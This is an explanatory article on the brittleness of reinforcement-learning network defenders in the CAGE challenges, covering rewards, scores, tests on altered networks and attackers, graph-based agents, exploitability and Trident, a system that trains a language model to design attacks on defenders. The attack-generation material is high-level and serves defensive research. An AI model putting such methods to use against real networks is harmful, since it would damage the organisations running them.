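# Brittleness of reinforcement-learning cyber defense agents in the CAGE challenges

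## The simulator, the four challenges and the early results, 2021–2024

The CAGE challenges are public competitions to build software agents that defend a simulated computer network against a simulated intruder. The Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE) is a working group of The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), through which defense science agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States share research. The group has run four challenges since August 2021, all on the same simulator, the Cyber Operations Research Gym (CybORG). Most of the best-known agents learned by reinforcement learning, and they defend well under the conditions they trained in. Many are brittle, meaning that they lose much of that performance after a small change to the network, the attacker or the simulator.

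Companies already automate part of their response to intrusions with playbooks, fixed rules that isolate or reimage a machine when a known signature appears. Reinforcement learning would replace these with learned rules. As of November 2026, Rice, Park and Kwasinski knew of no defender in production that had learned its responses this way (*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, 2026). Researchers have tried out such defenders almost only in simulation or on small test networks, and they have used the CAGE series more than any other testbed.

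### Reinforcement learning and CybORG

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it receives an observation, picks an action and gets a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward over an episode, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The designer needs to specify only the reward, not how to reach the goal, as *Canaries and Whistles* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2023) explains. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network holds the policy.

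Network defense is partially observable because the agent sees alerts but not the true state of each machine, and an employee's ordinary work can trigger the same alert as an intrusion. Most CAGE defenders learn with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). After each batch of experience, PPO makes the actions that turned out better than average more likely and the others less likely. It clips the size of the change so that one batch cannot ruin the policy.

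Agents are trained in simulation because they need an enormous number of episodes. Live attacks on a production network would disrupt the business that depends on it, and a copy built from virtual machines is slow. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) cites a project in which one episode on a handful of virtual hosts took 20 to 30 minutes. At 20 minutes each, a million episodes run one after another would take 38 years. A simulator runs them quickly, but the agent learns the simulator's rules, which may differ from those of a real network. This difference is called the sim-to-real gap.

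Standen, Lucas and colleagues tried to narrow the gap in *CybORG* (2021) by pairing a simulator with an emulator, a network of virtual machines on Amazon's cloud. The simulator is a finite state machine in which an action changes the state of the network if its preconditions hold. The emulator is closed source, according to *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023), so outside researchers have mostly worked with the simulator alone.

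### The four challenges

| Challenge | Open | What the entrants defend | Defending agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1 | August 2021 to February 2022 | A small company network of 13 hosts | One |
| CAGE 2 | April to July 2022 | The same network, with many more actions to choose from | One |
| CAGE 3 | September 2022 to February 2023 | A radio network of 18 drones with malware in their firmware | Up to 18, one per drone |
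| CAGE 4 | February to May 2024 | A military network with a new random layout each episode | Five |

Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group counted 4 submissions to the first challenge and 20 to the second. Researchers kept using CAGE 2 after the competition ended. By October 2024 they had tried more than 30 methods on it, according to Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024) in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*. Much of the evidence on brittleness comes from CAGE 2.

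### CAGE 2 in detail

The network serves a factory and has three subnets. The first holds five user machines, and the second holds three enterprise servers and the defender's machine. The third holds three operational hosts and the operational server, which keeps the factory running and is the attacker's target. Firewalls block direct routes from the first subnet to the third. The attacker (red) starts each episode on one user machine, and the defender (blue) can never remove it from that machine.

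At every step the defender receives 52 bits, four for each of the 13 hosts. The Alan Turing Institute's developer guide, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *cyborg_plus_plus* page, lists 0000 for no activity, 1000 for a scan, 1011 for an exploit in the previous turn, 0011 for an exploit some turns ago, and 0010 for an attempt by the defender to remove the attacker, whether or not it worked. The hosts always come in the same order, so bits 5 to 8 describe the first enterprise server in every episode. An agent can therefore learn how to respond to those bits without learning anything about enterprise servers, which causes problems when the network changes.

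The bits are also unreliable. Most exploits have a 5% chance of going undetected, and simulated ordinary users (green agents) set off false alerts.

The defender has 145 actions. Two need no target: Sleep, which does nothing, and Monitor, which sweeps the whole network for alerts. The other 143 come from eleven types of action, each of which can be applied to any of the 13 hosts. Analyse inspects a host closely. Remove evicts an attacker who has only user-level access. Restore resets the host to a clean state and works even against an attacker with root access, meaning full control. The remaining types plant decoys, which are fake services on which an exploit always fails.

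Entrants faced three scripted attackers. B-line starts with the network layout and takes a short route from a user machine through two enterprise servers to the operational server. Meander starts with no information about the network and tries to take over every host in a subnet before moving to the next. The third attacker does nothing, which tests whether the defender leaves a healthy network alone.

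Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, the organizers' own account, give the reward at each step as

$$R = -0.1\,(H - 1) - S - B - 10\,I$$

Here $H$ is the number of user and operational hosts on which the attacker has root access. The $-1$ excludes the starting machine, which the defender cannot clean. $S$ is the number of servers under the attacker's control, $B$ is 1 if the defender used Restore, and $I$ is 1 if the attacker is disrupting the operational server. The developer guide lists the same four values and adds that the 10-point penalty repeats at every step until the defender restores the server. No term is positive, so the best possible score is zero.

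Take a 30-step episode against B-line in which the defender does nothing and every attack succeeds at the first try. On each new machine the attacker needs three steps: list the services, exploit one, escalate to root. It also spends one step scanning each of the first two subnets. That gives it a user machine at step 4, an enterprise server at step 7, another at step 11 and the operational server at step 14, with disruption from step 15 on. The bill is then:

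- user machine, 27 steps at 0.1: 2.7
- first enterprise server, 24 steps at 1: 24
- second enterprise server, 20 steps at 1: 20
- operational server, 17 steps at 1: 17
- disruption, 16 steps at 10: 160

Simple arithmetic gives a score of −223.7, close to the −218.65 the organizers measured in the simulator for a defender that does nothing in this setting.

Even a little defense can greatly reduce the losses. If the defender restores the user machine at step 4, as the attacker tries to escalate, the Restore takes precedence and the defender has lost 1 point so far. If it reacts only after losing the first enterprise server, restoring that server at step 8 and the user machine at step 9, it has lost 3.5 points. If a decoy catches the first exploit, the defender loses no points.

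### What the scores looked like

The organizers ran each entry for 1,000 episodes against each attacker at lengths of 30, 50 and 100 steps, and added up the nine averages. Wolk and colleagues reproduce the official baselines next to the winning total, which came from CardiffUni, a team at Cardiff University. In the table below, CardiffUni's two 100-step figures are midpoints of the intervals that Kiely and colleagues published.

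| Defender | Total | B-line, 100 steps | Meander, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CardiffUni | −54.57 | −13.8 | −16.6 |
| PPO baseline | −95.47 | −30.19 | −22.21 |
| Restore only | −823.89 | −184.34 | −192.63 |
| Random actions | −2015.61 | −726.92 | −566.41 |
| No action | −3112.2 | −1134.03 | −972.43 |

Once B-line has everything it wants, each further step costs 13.1 points. CardiffUni's agent lost about that much in an entire 100-step episode.

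The Restore-only baseline is a rule that reacts to the latest alert. Its scores against B-line and Meander at all three lengths add up to −658.39. The other 165.5 points it lost must come from episodes against the attacker that does nothing, where only Restore can lose points. Those episodes total 180 steps, so the rule was restoring healthy machines in about nine of every ten steps. Much of the learned agents' improvement over this baseline came from knowing when not to respond to an alert.

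### How the winners worked

Mindrake, the team that won CAGE 1, trained two specialist agents with PPO, one against B-line and one against Meander. Each received a "curiosity" bonus for exploring situations whose outcomes it could not yet predict. The team then trained a third agent, the controller, only to choose which specialist should act at each step. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Highnam and colleagues, 2022) reports how each specialist performed on its own. The B-line specialist scored −10.80 against B-line and −61.05 against Meander. The Meander specialist scored −7.06 against Meander and −38.52 against B-line. With the controller choosing between them, the scores were −11.01 against B-line and −5.84 against Meander, about as good as those of a version that was told which attacker it faced.

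The hierarchy solved the problem that the challenge posed by recognizing which attacker it faced. Each specialist on its own lost more than five times as much against the attacker it had not trained against, even though both attackers had the same goal on the same network.

CardiffUni kept the idea of PPO specialists but replaced the trained controller with a hand-written selector. It also simplified the use of decoys. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) describes the agent as PPO combined with a greedy choice of decoy. In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) published a one-rule selector for their own agent. The rule classes an attacker as Meander if it scans two different hosts in the first four steps, and otherwise treats it as B-line or a harmless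 user. This works because the list of possible attackers is known and short. The selector would put a new attacker in one of the existing categories regardless of its behavior.

CardiffUni's agent became the benchmark for later agents. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) still used it as the baseline three years later.

### The organizers' verdict and CAGE 3

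Kiely and the other organizers concluded in 2023 that deep reinforcement learning is a suitable candidate for autonomous cyber defense, citing the agents' effectiveness and the variety of their strategies. The winner mostly analyzed hosts and removed the attacker early, while the second and third entries relied on decoys, and all three scored about the same. The second-placed agent also adapted its tactics to the attacker, concentrating on one type of decoy against B-line and using several types against Meander. Nearly every agent scored a perfect zero when there was no attack. However, the organizers added that more complex scenarios needed investigation.

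That caveat deserves more weight than it got, because the evaluation used the same network and attackers that entrants had during training. It could therefore show little more than that agents learn this task. The comparison with other methods was also limited. Only one entry did not use deep learning, and it was a tree search too slow to finish the evaluation. Hammar and colleagues later built a tree search that matched CardiffUni's agent with less than 15 seconds of computation per decision, but it needed a formal model of the scenario, which they derived from the source code.

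In the earlier CAGE 3, by contrast, the top solutions were generally heuristic, according to Bates and colleagues, who could find no efficient learned agent to use as a baseline. Malware could activate on any of the 18 drones, take it over and spread. The defenders lost a point for each message that failed to get through, and the lowest possible score was −9,000 over 500 steps. In July 2023 the top-ranked entry was Canary, a set of expert rules written by Hicks and colleagues, but they got their best result from a mixture of expert and trained agents.

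### CAGE 4 and three kinds of brittleness

CAGE 4 returned to an enterprise network and used a team of defenders. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025) argues for a team because a single agent scales poorly to large networks. Five blue agents guard separate parts of a military network and can exchange only 8-bit messages. To encourage robust agents, TTCP randomized the layout. In each episode, every security zone gets 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user machines, each running 1 to 5 services. Penalties now depend on whether the green agents, which simulate users, can complete their work. In one operational zone, a user's failed task incurs a 1-point penalty early in the episode and a 10-point penalty while that zone's mission is active. Actions also take time, and Restore incurs a penalty that the published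 reward tables omit.

An official CAGE 4 score is the average over 100 episodes of 500 steps against one stock attacker, FiniteStateRedAgent. This attacker tracks its progress on each host and draws its next action from a fixed table of probabilities. For example, when it has root access to a host and the subnet is already scanned, it is equally likely to disrupt the operational service or degrade the host's services.

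Brittleness here means a large loss of defensive performance after a small change from training conditions. It comes in three forms, and an agent can have one without the others.

An agent is brittle to network changes if it performs worse when hosts are moved, changed or added. CAGE 1 and 2 could not test for this because every episode used the same 13 machines in the same order. CAGE 4 tests for it, but only across the random layouts it generates.

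An agent is brittle to the attacker if it does worse when the intruder behaves differently from the ones it trained against. Mindrake's specialists were brittle in this way. A CAGE 4 score doesn't measure this brittleness, because entrants train against the same stock attacker used in scoring.

An agent is brittle to the simulator when it depends on details of the software that a real network lacks, such as bugs. In August 2022, after the CAGE 2 deadline, the organizers fixed two such bugs. One had made an exploit fail on two of the user machines, and the other had made the first observation show a scan of every host. CardiffUni's agent had earned its best scores on the version with the bugs, and Bates and colleagues retrained the agent on the corrected version before using it as their baseline.

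## Tests on changed networks and unfamiliar attackers, 2022–2025

A CAGE 2 defender always sees the hosts in the same order, so whatever it learns about a group of four bits applies to one particular host. Suppose a network has only two machines, a laptop described by bits 1 to 4 and a server described by bits 5 to 8. As in CAGE 2, the defender loses 0.1 points for each step that the attacker controls the laptop, 1 point for each step that the attacker controls the server, and 1 point each time it uses Restore. Remove has no penalty. An agent trained on this network could sensibly learn to use Restore on the server when bits 5 to 8 show a fresh exploit (1011), but only Remove on the laptop when bits 1 to 4 show the same pattern.

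If the two machines are swapped, an exploit on the server puts 1011 in bits 1 to 4, and the agent responds with Remove. If the exploit gave the attacker root access, the Remove fails and the agent loses a point at every step from then on. An exploit on the laptop triggers a Restore, which deducts a full point to prevent a loss of a tenth of a point per step. The agent can't detect the swap, because the bits match patterns it saw in training.

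Adding a machine is worse, because the agent's neural network can no longer run. A fourteenth host in CAGE 2 would lengthen the observation from 52 to 56 bits and the list of actions from 145 to 156, but the neural network has only 52 inputs and 145 outputs. Dudman and Bull (2025) point out in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* that such an agent fits only a network of identical size and topology, and that it needs retraining whenever a host joins or leaves.

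### Swapped servers and extra routes

Wolk and colleagues, whose team at Apple took second place in CAGE 2, tested how much this matters in practice. They ran their six competition entries on three altered versions of the CAGE 2 network, without retraining. All six build on PPO:

- Tuned PPO is a single model.
- Transfer Learning is a single model trained on one attacker and episode length after another.
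- TL + Embedding uses a similar schedule and also learns a representation of the actions.
- HPPO has one policy to choose the action and another to choose the host.
- Ensemble takes a vote among seven models.
- Multi-Ensemble takes a vote among five ensembles.

Scenario 3 swaps the names and operating systems of four user machines, as well as the order in which the attacker discovers the next hosts. Scenario 4 swaps the names and operating systems of two enterprise servers but does not change the attacker's route. Scenario 5 leaves the hosts unchanged but adds routes. Normally two user machines lead to one enterprise server and two lead to another, but in Scenario 5 all four lead to both.

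Scenarios 3 and 4 have the same structure as the original network under different labels, so they should be no harder for a defender that ignores labels. The do-nothing and Restore-only baselines did score within a few percent of their usual totals. The trained agents did not:

| Agent | Place in CAGE 2 | Original network | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Ensemble | 2 | −57.14 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
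| Ensemble | 6 | −58.62 | −183.6 | −74.1 |
| Transfer Learning | 8 | −69.91 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| TL + Embedding | 9 | −72.26 | −172.5 | −103.5 |
| Tuned PPO | 10 | −73.44 | −165.6 | −74.3 |
| HPPO | 14 | −120.15 | −255.6 | −117.4 |

Swapping two of the 13 hosts roughly tripled the losses of the two ensembles. These increases are far larger than the noise, since the 95% confidence intervals on the competition scores were under 2 points either way. The competition ranking also predicted robustness poorly. Transfer Learning, which had placed eighth, scored better than both ensembles in Scenario 4.

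Wolk and colleagues blame the decoys. A decoy built for one operating system doesn't run on another, and the agents had learned which decoy to plant on which server. This would explain why Ensemble's 100-step score against Meander fell from −19.81 to −46.2, even though Meander's route had not changed. Other CAGE 2 agents also seem to have relied heavily on decoys. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025), Claypoole and four co-authors examined the entries from CardiffUni and Mindrake and found that decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given the attacker privileged access directly. Both agents cleared intrusions quickly, but most of their Removes had no effect, and they used Restore on hosts where Remove would have been enough. An agent could therefore score well without choosing each action well, provided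 that its decoys were in the right places.

B-line caused most of the damage in Scenario 3. Transfer Learning's 100-step score fell from −19.82 to −50.6 against B-line, but only from −18.24 to −22.8 against Meander, which takes over every user machine before moving on anyway. Tuned PPO's total score worsened the least, by 29.6% compared with the original network. Wolk and colleagues suspect that its training happened to settle on a strategy that suited this change, which is consistent with its score worsening by 125.5% in Scenario 4.

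Scenario 5 was much milder. Tuned PPO lost 1.2%, HPPO gained 2.3%, and the other four lost between 24.5% and 43.2%.

How worrying this is depends on which changes a real deployment would face. Wolk and colleagues consider Scenarios 3 and 4 the least likely, because a defender usually knows some facts about each host, and they expect real mismatches to look more like Scenario 5. Even the worst total in Scenario 4, HPPO's −255.6, is far better than the Restore-only rule's score of about −658 against the same two attackers on the original network. However, none of the three scenarios adds a machine to the network, which is the most ordinary change, because these agents could not have run on the enlarged network.

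### Attackers that are slower or less efficient

Wolk and colleagues also built a new attacker, RandomMeander, by making an older one, Meander, less efficient. Meander keeps a list of the hosts it has exploited and doesn't attack them again unless its latest exploit failed. RandomMeander drops this restriction, so it wastes turns on machines it already controls but also returns to machines that the defender has cleaned. Over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, the do-nothing defender's score rose from −972.43 against Meander to −794.0 against RandomMeander, so the new attacker does about 18% less damage when unopposed. The random and Restore-only baselines also scored better against RandomMeander.

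Five of the six trained agents did worse. Tuned PPO fell from −22.82 to −37.54, the two ensembles and Transfer Learning lost about 7 points each, and TL + Embedding lost fewer than 3. HPPO improved from −57.89 to −42.08. The five probably did worse because they had never faced an attacker that retakes hosts it has lost. A host that the defender cleans during a Meander attack mostly stays clean, so an agent trained against Meander can neglect it afterwards with little risk.

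These losses are small in points. Even the worst of the six agents lost less than a quarter as many as the Restore-only rule. RandomMeander, a weaker attacker, did more damage, which is more troubling because nobody had designed it to exploit these agents. Wolk and colleagues note that some untested strategy may work even better against them.

A harmless-looking change in an attacker's behavior can greatly worsen the score of an agent that relies on recognizing its attacker. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, King, Bowman and Huang (2025) made "Sleepy" versions of B-line and Meander, which have a 50% chance of doing nothing at each turn and otherwise behave as before. They compare this to a defender trained on automated attacks meeting a slower human for the first time. In the worst case, CardiffUni's score became 1,982% worse. If that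 applied to its usual score of −16.60 in a 100-step game against Meander, the new score would be about −346.

The cause was the hand-written selector that chooses between CardiffUni's two specialists. It picked the B-line specialist against the slowed Meander. King and colleagues' own agent, which uses the same policy against both attackers, scored 50% better against the slowed B-line than against the original, and about the same or slightly better against the slowed Meander.

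King and colleagues credit their agent's graph-based design for this. The agent also had no selector to mislead, which is a simpler explanation and fits equally well. They did not run an ordinary PPO agent without a selector against the Sleepy attackers, so their test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Reading the network as a graph

The graph design does address the problem in the two-machine example, which comes from giving the agent a list. A graph agent works in four steps:

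1. Each host becomes a node with features such as its operating system and whether it is a server. Edges connect it to its subnet, its open connections and any files of interest found on it.
2. Each node's features are combined with those of its neighbors, in a process called message passing. In simplified form, a node $v$ with neighbors $N(v)$ gets the new vector
$$h_v' = \sigma\left(W \cdot \operatorname{mean}_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} h_u + b\right)$$
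where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and the learned weights $W$ and $b$ are the same for every node. King and colleagues do this twice, so each vector carries information from up to two links away.
3. One small neural network $f$ scores every action for every host, using only that host's vector.
4. The scores become probabilities across all pairs of action and host:
$$P(a, v) = \frac{e^{f_a(h_v)}}{\sum_u \sum_c e^{f_c(h_u)}}$$

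The agent can now learn to restore an exploited server wherever it appears. If the hosts swap places, their scores swap too. A new host adds a row of scores but no new weights, so the agent can run without retraining. Such an agent is called inductive.

King and colleagues built two inductive versions. The simple version follows the steps above. The attention version also computes a summary of the whole network and attaches it to each host's vector, so that the agent can weigh acting on that host against acting on a distant one. For comparison, they built a fixed-order graph agent, which uses message passing but then joins the host vectors end to end in a set order, as the older agents do with their bits.

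Shuffling the positions of all the hosts in CAGE 2 changed the scores of both inductive agents by less than 2%. The fixed-order agent's score fell from −57.30 on the original network to −1,950.72, close to the score for random actions (about −1,999).

The inductive agent's result follows from its design, since an agent that never uses the order cannot react to a change in it. The fixed-order agent's result is more surprising, because this agent had coped with Wolk and colleagues' three scenarios better than the earlier agents and was also the one that handled the Sleepy attackers well. Its robustness to an unfamiliar attacker and to a few swapped hosts did not protect it against a full shuffle.

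The inductive design did modestly worse than CardiffUni on the standard task. The attention version scored −60.14 and the simple version −62.08, against −54.57 for CardiffUni. An operator would probably accept the attention version's 10% loss to avoid retraining after every change to the network.

Changing the number of hosts is a harder test, because the design guarantees that the agent will run but not that it will defend well. Adding or deleting a single host made little difference in most cases. However, the simple version did worse when an enterprise server was removed, because it rarely defended the user subnet and, with only a local view of each host, could not tell when to switch to defending it. Both versions did worse when King and colleagues added eight user machines, and the attention version declined more.

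King and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Yawning Titan, a more abstract simulator where a perfect score is 1. They trained each agent on one random network and tested it on 50 new ones of the same size. With 40 hosts, the attention version scored 0.9955 and the simple version 0.9308, while an agent with a standard list of observations scored 0.1683. With 10 hosts, however, the simple version scored only 0.2681, close to the list-based agent's 0.2511, so an inductive design does not guarantee that an agent will learn a general rule. They suggest that the larger training network exposed the agents to more varied situations.

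### Two other graph agents in CAGE 2

In *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks*, Nyberg and Johnson (2024) removed hosts from the CAGE 2 network one at a time to make seven versions with 16 down to 10 hosts (their count for the original network appears to include its three routers). They trained graph agents only on the 13-host version and only against Meander. They also trained a separate agent with ordinary list-based observations for each version. Averaged over all seven versions, the best graph agent scored −113, the list-based agents trained for each version scored −78, and untrained list-based agents scored −2,104.

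One graph agent recovered most of the benefit of seven specialist agents, on networks both larger and smaller than the one it was trained on. But the result was not very stable. Another graph agent, which differed mainly in using a summary of the whole network, scored −270 with a standard deviation of 252. Training one graph agent also took longer than training all seven specialists, since a graph agent took about 40 minutes and each specialist about 4.

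Nyberg and Johnson had to make the task easier. They removed the decoys and took the attacker's starting machine off the list of hosts the defender can act on. The standard four bits per host do not show that the starting machine is impossible to clean, or which operating system and free ports a decoy would need. A list-based agent can still learn these facts because each host's position in the list identifies it, but this information is lost when the hosts become interchangeable nodes. Some of what the list-based agents had learned was therefore memorized detail about the CAGE 2 network rather than how to defend a network. King and colleagues could keep the decoys because they gave their agent the operating systems and ports directly.

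In *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence*, Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues (2025) also kept the full set of actions. Each host in their graph has only three features: its subnet, its number of open ports and whether it holds malicious files. The agent learns how much weight to give each neighbor's message. They trained it against Meander on the original network, then tested it after adding or removing user machines. Its median scores were close to those of agents trained on each altered network.

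The transferred agent had a longer tail of bad episodes, particularly on the networks that differed most from the original. In these episodes the attacker disrupts the operational server, which carries a penalty of 10 points per step. A company would care more about them than about the median, so "comparable performance" is a generous description of the result. Sandoval and colleagues also found that CybORG creates connections between hosts that its own configuration file does not imply. Their agent kept working despite the wrong network map, but they did not measure how much error it could tolerate or test it against an unfamiliar attacker.

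### Random layouts in CAGE 4

CAGE 4 varied the network between episodes as part of the competition itself. It reserved 16 places for hosts in each subnet, so a list-based agent could still enter, but a place that held a machine in one episode might be empty in the next. King and colleagues report that the organizers, in their review of the competition, identified failure to adapt to these random layouts as the main weakness of the other learned entries. That diagnosis is plausible, but King, Bowman and Huang had a competing entry and also co-wrote the organizers' paper (Kiely and colleagues).

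Their entry, KEEP, finished fifth overall and was the highest-placed entry that did not rely on heuristics. It consists of five copies of the attention version, each trained independently to defend its own part of the network. The agents use their 8-bit messages to report which of their subnets contain a compromised host, and each agent adds the reports it receives to its graph as features of the distant subnets. KEEP can also block or allow traffic between two subnets, scoring each action from the vectors of both subnets. Four of the five agents concentrated on firewall rules, while the one defending the largest part of the network spent more of its time analyzing hosts.

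A defender that can handle networks of any size does not necessarily perform well. Dudman and Bull built TERLA, another size-independent defender for CAGE 4. It compresses the graph into 70 numbers and chooses among five general actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host". A fixed rule then finds the host that fits the description. One TERLA agent, reused in all five parts of the network, scored −2,048, while ordinary PPO agents scored −2,825 and doing nothing scored −6,650. KEEP's published score is −193.68. TERLA doesn't use messages or firewall actions, which may account for part of the gap. The single agent had also trained on all five parts of the network, so the experiment shows that one policy can serve several subnets, but not whether it can defend an unfamiliar subnet.

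The evidence on unfamiliar layouts is stronger for KEEP. Rice and colleagues reproduced its score, getting an average of −191.34 from four runs over the same 100 random layouts. They also found that the released code trains KEEP on a single random draw of the scenario. If the released weights came from that code, KEEP learned on one layout and then defended a hundred others about as well as reported. But the attacker was the same in all of them, and KEEP's score fell to −1,115.65 when Rice and colleagues replaced it with one that concentrates on disrupting services.

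## Attackers that adapt to the defender, 2024–2026

The attackers in the tests so far, including RandomMeander and the slowed versions of B-line and Meander, all followed scripts that did not depend on the defender. A real intruder would look for the defender's weaknesses, and anyone with a copy of the defender could practice against it first. A military defender may also run where it is hard to retrain, against opponents with the resources to invent new attacks, as Miles notes in *AI vs. AI*, a 2024 poster from the consultancy Frazer-Nash. *SoK: The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity* (2026), a review of the field by McFadden, Foley and colleagues, lists testing against a fixed attacker among the most common evaluation pitfalls, according to *TRIDENT* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026).

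### Best responses and exploitability

A best response is the strategy that earns the attacker the most against one particular defender. Exploitability is what the attacker gains by switching to it. If $U(b, r)$ is the attacker's average payoff when defender $b$ meets attacker $r$, then

$$E(b, r) = \max_{r'} U(b, r') - U(b, r)$$

Mindrake's two CAGE 1 specialists illustrate how an attacker can gain by adapting to the defender. Suppose the attacker can choose only between B-line and Meander, and its payoff is the defender's loss. An attacker using B-line against the B-line specialist gains 61.05 − 10.80 = 50.25 points by switching to Meander, and one using Meander against the Meander specialist gains 38.52 − 7.06 = 31.46 points by switching to B-line.

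If the defender picks a specialist at random before each episode, choosing the B-line specialist 38.5% of the time, it loses an average of 27.85 points against either of the attacker's scripts. The attacker therefore gains nothing by switching, and exploitability is zero. If the attacker also mixes its two scripts in the right proportions, the result is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its own mixture.

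However, a defense with zero exploitability isn't necessarily good. Mindrake's trained controller lost far less to both attackers than the random mixture did, even though an attacker using Meander could gain 5.17 points by switching strategies.

With more than a handful of possible strategies, nobody can check them all. Researchers instead train an attacker against the defender and treat the result as an approximate best response. The double oracle algorithm does this repeatedly for both sides:

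1. Simulate every defender in a pool against every attacker in another pool, and record the payoffs.
2. Compute the equilibrium, which gives the probability with which each side should pick each member of its pool.
3. Train a new attacker against the mixture of defenders and a new defender against the mixture of attackers, then add both to the pools.
4. Repeat until neither newcomer does better than the existing mixture.

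This takes a lot of computation because every round needs new training runs and the number of pairs to simulate grows with the product of the two pool sizes, from 100 pairs with ten policies a side to 400 with twenty. In *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) reduce the computation by simulating only the pairs most likely to affect the equilibrium and predicting the results of the others, though they tested this on simulators other than CybORG.

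### A negative exploitability in CAGE 2

Palmer, Swaby and colleagues at BAE Systems applied this kind of training to CAGE 2 in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (2025). They extended the double oracle algorithm with an extra reward that speeds up the training of each best response, and they let several training methods propose new policies so that the pools can contain different kinds of agent. The final defender is a weighted mixture of agents from successive generations.

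Miles reports that exploitability in CAGE 2, measured with attackers trained by PPO, fell from 39.52 to −12.50. In PrimAITE, another simulator, exploitability fell by 81%, from 0.01938 to 0.0036, though attackers evolved by a genetic algorithm could still gain something at the end.

Under the exact definition, exploitability can't be negative, because the attacker can always keep its current strategy and gain zero. The −12.50 means the newly trained attacker did worse than the attackers already in use. Miles treats any value at or below zero as the desired outcome, since the attacker failed to find a better response. That is a sensible reason to stop training. The drop from 39.52 is also evidence that the defender became harder for PPO to beat. But the negative value doesn't prove that no better attack exists, and the 12.50 points below zero are not a safety margin, because a weaker search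 would have produced an even lower number.

How much this matters depends on how good PPO is at finding attacks, which the CAGE 4 results below call into question.

### Trident

Trident, built by Masukawa and colleagues, uses language models to design attackers for a particular defender. A summarizer condenses the logs of earlier attacks, keeping milestones, such as successful exploits, and a sample of the failures. A planner reads the summary and proposes a strategy. A third model turns the strategy into a program that the simulator can run, with up to three attempts to fix errors.

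Only the planner learns. It is a model with 7 billion parameters from Qwen2.5, a family that Alibaba released in 2024. For each summary it proposes eight strategies, and the simulator plays them against the defender. Strategy $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ for events such as gaining root access or disrupting a service, with deductions for failed exploits and broken programs. Training then makes a strategy more or less likely according to how it compares with the other seven:

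$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

This reward tracks the damage well even though it doesn't use the defender's score. In CAGE 4, its correlation with that score was between −0.87 and −0.94.

Trident adapts to the defender between episodes rather than during them. Its planner produces a complete strategy in advance, and the resulting program then follows its own rules. In CAGE 4, the program changes how the stock attacker chooses hosts and actions and how it processes its observations, but not which actions it can take.

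Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate planner against each of four CAGE 4 defenders. The first was the graph agent KEEP, which they retrained from its published code. Two came from H-MARL, a hierarchical design that Singh, Rathbun and colleagues introduced in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2025). The fourth, MARL, is a simpler team whose agents each learn with PPO from their own local observations.

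H-MARL divides the defense into smaller tasks, such as investigating the network and recovering hosts, and uses PPO to train a policy for each. A master policy selects which one acts. The master is a set of hand-written rules in H-MARL Expert and is learned in H-MARL Meta. The agents also store each alert until they have dealt with the host concerned, which helps because CAGE 4 reports an event only once. H-MARL's policies correspond to tasks, not to attackers as Mindrake's specialists do, so the master doesn't have to identify the attacker. Singh and colleagues report a score of −129.53 for H-MARL Expert, the better of the two versions.

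The table shows each defender's average score over 500 episodes, repeated in three runs. The untrained planner is the same 7-billion-parameter model before training against the defender. Its averages leave out programs that failed to run.

| Defender | Stock attacker | PPO attacker | Untrained planner | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP (retrained) | −202.34 | −311.11 | −498.74 | −2,083.68 |
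| H-MARL Expert | −132.63 | −271.88 | −598.09 | −849.85 |
| "HMARL4" | −940.87 | −314.52 | −1,701.01 | −2,241.72 |
| MARL | −171.09 | −262.13 | −435.84 | −1,716.73 |

Masukawa and colleagues never define the label "HMARL4". Whatever it is, it was already doing badly against the stock attacker.

Trident increased the four defenders' losses by an average of 628%. This average gives a lot of weight to the defenders that started with small losses. The four defenders' combined losses rose by 376%.

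Trident needed little practice to do this. By the reported checkpoint, each planner had used 1.2 million simulator steps, or 2,400 episodes, whereas Masukawa and colleagues had used 500,000 episodes to retrain KEEP. The planner is also small and old by current standards. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no active defenders, unaided in every completed run.

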